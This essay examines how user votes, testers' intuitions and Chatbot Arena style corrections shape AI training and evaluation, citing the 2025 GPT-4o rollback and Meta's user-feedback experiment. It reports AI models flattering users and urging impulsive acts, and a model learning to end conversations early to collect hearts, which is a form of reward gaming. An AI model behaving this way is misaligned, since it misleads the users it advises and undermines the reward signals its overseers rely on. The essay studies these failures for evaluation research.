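The preference reward model alone scored almost 10 points higher than the rubric alone, and adding the two scores gave only a small further gain. The two scores overlap, so a simple sum counts some qualities twice. The method in the last row removes the overlap. If an answer's preference score is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for its prompt, and its rubric scores predict 1.0, the method keeps only the remaining 0.5. It then rescales this remainder so that what the rubric misses counts as much as each subject the rubric covers.

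That remainder is close to an articulability gap turned into a training signal. It could include a preference for good rhythm, but also a preference for padding. A language model judged the answers on Arena Hard, so the improvement doesn't show which of these the trained model learned. Researchers could ask readers to compare its answers with those of the rubric-only model, and separately check whether the new reward gives a padded copy of an answer a higher score than the original.

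## Deployed systems: user votes and testers' unexplained doubts

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from their users, who press a thumbs-up or a heart and seldom say why. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly on votes like these. Users who tried the update liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something about it was off. OpenAI trusted the users and released the update. It withdrew the update within days because it flattered people.

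### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the details. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, its written description of how models should behave. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

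An invented example shows how a small change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the users' signal adds 2. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery changes the total reward by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages it. At 60%, flattery changes the reward by −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages it.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked with the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between favorable test results and a few people's impressions.

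OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new model praised users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to block a release on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

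In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a partly independent account for The New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

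If the reporters are right, the testers' doubt was at least partly articulable, and the company lacked a way to measure sycophancy more than it lacked words to describe it. The problem wasn't new, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

### Why the testers' doubts deserved more trust

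Neither the users' votes nor the testers' remark that the model felt off came with an adequate reason. Training only on explained judgments would have kept the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes out of the reward, and the same rule applied to release decisions would have led OpenAI to ignore the testers. OpenAI used the votes and overruled the testers. The votes misled the company while the testers' remark was a useful warning, and since both lacked an adequate reason, that lack can't explain the difference.

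Users and testers differed partly in what they were judging. A thumbs-up usually applies to a single answer, and one compliment on a business plan may do no harm. A model that compliments every plan is useless as an adviser, but a user who sees only their own conversation may not notice that it does this. The testers had talked with the model at length and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, so they were better placed to notice a pattern.

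Users were also judging answers about themselves. Someone who enjoys hearing that their idea is brilliant isn't well placed to mark the answer down for flattery. Because many users will err in the same direction, a larger A/B test would have measured their enthusiasm more precisely without revealing the problem. Paid raters' labels show a similar bias toward agreement.

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition, regular cues and a chance to learn from feedback, are also reasons to trust the testers over the user votes. A model's tone offers fairly regular cues, and experienced testers had seen earlier updates and could learn how people received them. A user who presses thumbs-up gets no feedback on whether the advice was good.

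This explanation is easier to give in hindsight. OpenAI's accounts don't report how often testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out well. If testers felt uneasy about four updates and only one caused trouble, blocking all four would hold back three good updates to stop one bad one. Nathan Lambert points out in his newsletter, Interconnects, that it can be very hard to pin down what is wrong with an odd model, and that "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky". He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of other signals to check.

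The complaints after the release weren't reliable evidence about the testers' judgment either. They came from the most vocal users, who may differ from the people in the A/B test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the version OpenAI went back to.

In its first account, OpenAI proposed measuring satisfaction over a longer period. That might help, depending on the measure used. Four employees told the reporters that people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the flattering version, so counting return visits would also have favored the update.

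### A controlled test of users' reactions

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its case how much the votes contributed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment that Meta ran on its own chatbot. Users could leave a heart on any answer, and did so on about 0.1% of them. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which would get a heart. They then used this prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of a language model that differed only in how much weight the prediction had. They randomly assigned users to a version.

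| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

With the heaviest weight, answers therefore received 28% more hearts, or about 280 more per million answers (95% confidence interval 187 to 374). The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats answers as independent although one person may have rated several. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices, so its decline shows a conflict between users' and annotators' preferences and doesn't prove that the answers got worse.

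The goodbyes are easier to interpret. Users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the most heavily trained version of the language model began ending conversations that users hadn't finished. It repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. A heart on a farewell may have meant "thanks for your help". Asking even a small sample of users for a short written reason could have revealed this and might have prevented the mistake.

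Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users left hearts. Unexplained reactions can thus be highly predictable and still a poor guide to quality. Han and colleagues concluded that hearts mainly capture a positive tone. Users may have wanted some of that warmth, since the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

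The experiment is strong evidence about the effect of adding one unexplained signal to training. It didn't include a group that gave reasons for its hearts, so it can't show whether explained reactions would have worked better.

### Correcting public votes for style

Chatbot Arena, whose voters often punish appropriate refusals, ranks models by visitors' choices between two anonymous answers. It fits a Bradley–Terry formula in which each model, rather than each answer, has a strength β. In 2024 its operators, then called LMSYS, added terms for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the method, which amounts to

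P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z terms compare the answers' length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each is

z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

rescaled so that the terms are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients γ together from all the votes.

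Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 56% of the time. If model A's answers were always that much longer than model B's and won 56% of votes, the two models would tie in the corrected ranking, because length would account for the whole difference.

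The correction moved some models a long way in the overall ranking, where several models can tie for a place:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length only | Corrected for formatting only | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

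The corrected ranking may still be inaccurate, because correcting for length may also remove some credit for real quality. LMSYS warns that the two may be correlated, for example when an answer to a hard question explains its steps.

In 2025, the site's operators tried adding emojis and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena, as the site is now called, attributes the second result to requests such as "Roast me". Those users asked for a harsh tone, but a single coefficient for harshness would treat it the same as gratuitous rudeness.

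### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model and cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, and fell to fifth place after correction for style. The version Meta released ranked 32nd.

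The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid testing a customized one. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the published benchmark results "were fudged a little bit", as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

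The style correction moved the experimental version down only three places, leaving it far above the released version. The correction may have missed some of what Meta had tuned, such as tone, or the experimental version may have been better in ways that voters were right to reward. Ranks also exaggerate the difference between the two versions, because many models had nearly the same score.

A developer can also optimize for votes by testing many versions and publishing the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had 27 private models on the site shortly before the Llama 4 release. If 27 models are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 20 points, luck alone will put the highest score about 20 points too high.

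The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their detailed discussion. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between models. They put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own site.

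When a developer picks the version that voters like best, collecting new votes removes the luck from its score. But if voters like that version because it flatters them, the new votes will favor it too.

### Discarding votes and adjusting them

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records both ways of handling unreliable votes. In July 2025, the site discarded about 10% of votes because they came from heavily repeated prompts, and up to 4% because users had tried to make a model reveal its identity. In September, it began removing votes from people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. None of these filters depends on voters explaining their choices.

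In May 2026, the site instead adjusted for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena kept the votes and added a term for each bias to the regression, much like the terms for style.

The difference matters when a bias affects many votes slightly. Suppose two equally good models meet 1,000 times, and voters choose the left-hand answer 55% of the time. If the first model appears on the left in 800 of those contests, it will win about 530, or 53%, and look better than it is. Discarding half the votes at random would leave its share at about 53%. Discarding every vote for the left-hand answer would be worse, because the second model would then win 360 of the remaining 450. Including a term for position corrects the estimate and keeps the other information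 in the votes.

Even for a known bias, the right correction may depend on the task. Arena stopped applying its style correction to search results in August 2025 after noticing that style affected those votes differently. Discarding votes makes more sense than correcting them when they carry no information, as when someone clicks at random.

Han and colleagues faced the same choice when their reward model penalized proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they kept the data and used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. OpenAI could similarly have kept the thumbs signal and added a penalty for flattery, like the one Shapira and colleagues propose for agreeing with false beliefs.

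### Combining votes, testers and written specifications

OpenAI's 2025 account describes how the company wants to combine these signals. User votes can contribute to training and inform release decisions, the Model Spec states the intended behavior, and testers' judgments can block a release. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presented the Model Spec as a public framework, because the company wants outsiders to be able to "read, inspect, and debate" its intentions. It also called the Model Spec partly a target that models don't yet fully meet. On the same day, Guo and Wolfe released tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026).

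Such tests address one cause of the 2025 failure, which was that the company had a written rule against sycophancy but no release test for it. They can't catch faults that nobody has described yet, and a tester's vague unease is most useful for finding those. These are the company's descriptions of its own methods, and they don't establish how it would act if users loved a model that its testers distrusted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that commercial pressure remained strong. In October 2025, after some users complained that a safer model felt colder, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end.

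Explicit measures can also mislead. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents based on votes and other signals, such as file downloads and retries. One score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and a model that got things right the first time earned none. Arena changed the formula in September for this reason.

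Companies could find out how much to trust testers' doubts by recording them. Before each release, every tester would note whether the model seemed wrong and, if possible, why. Months later, people who hadn't seen the notes would judge which releases had caused problems. After enough releases, companies could see how often unexplained doubts were right and whether doubts with reasons were right more often.
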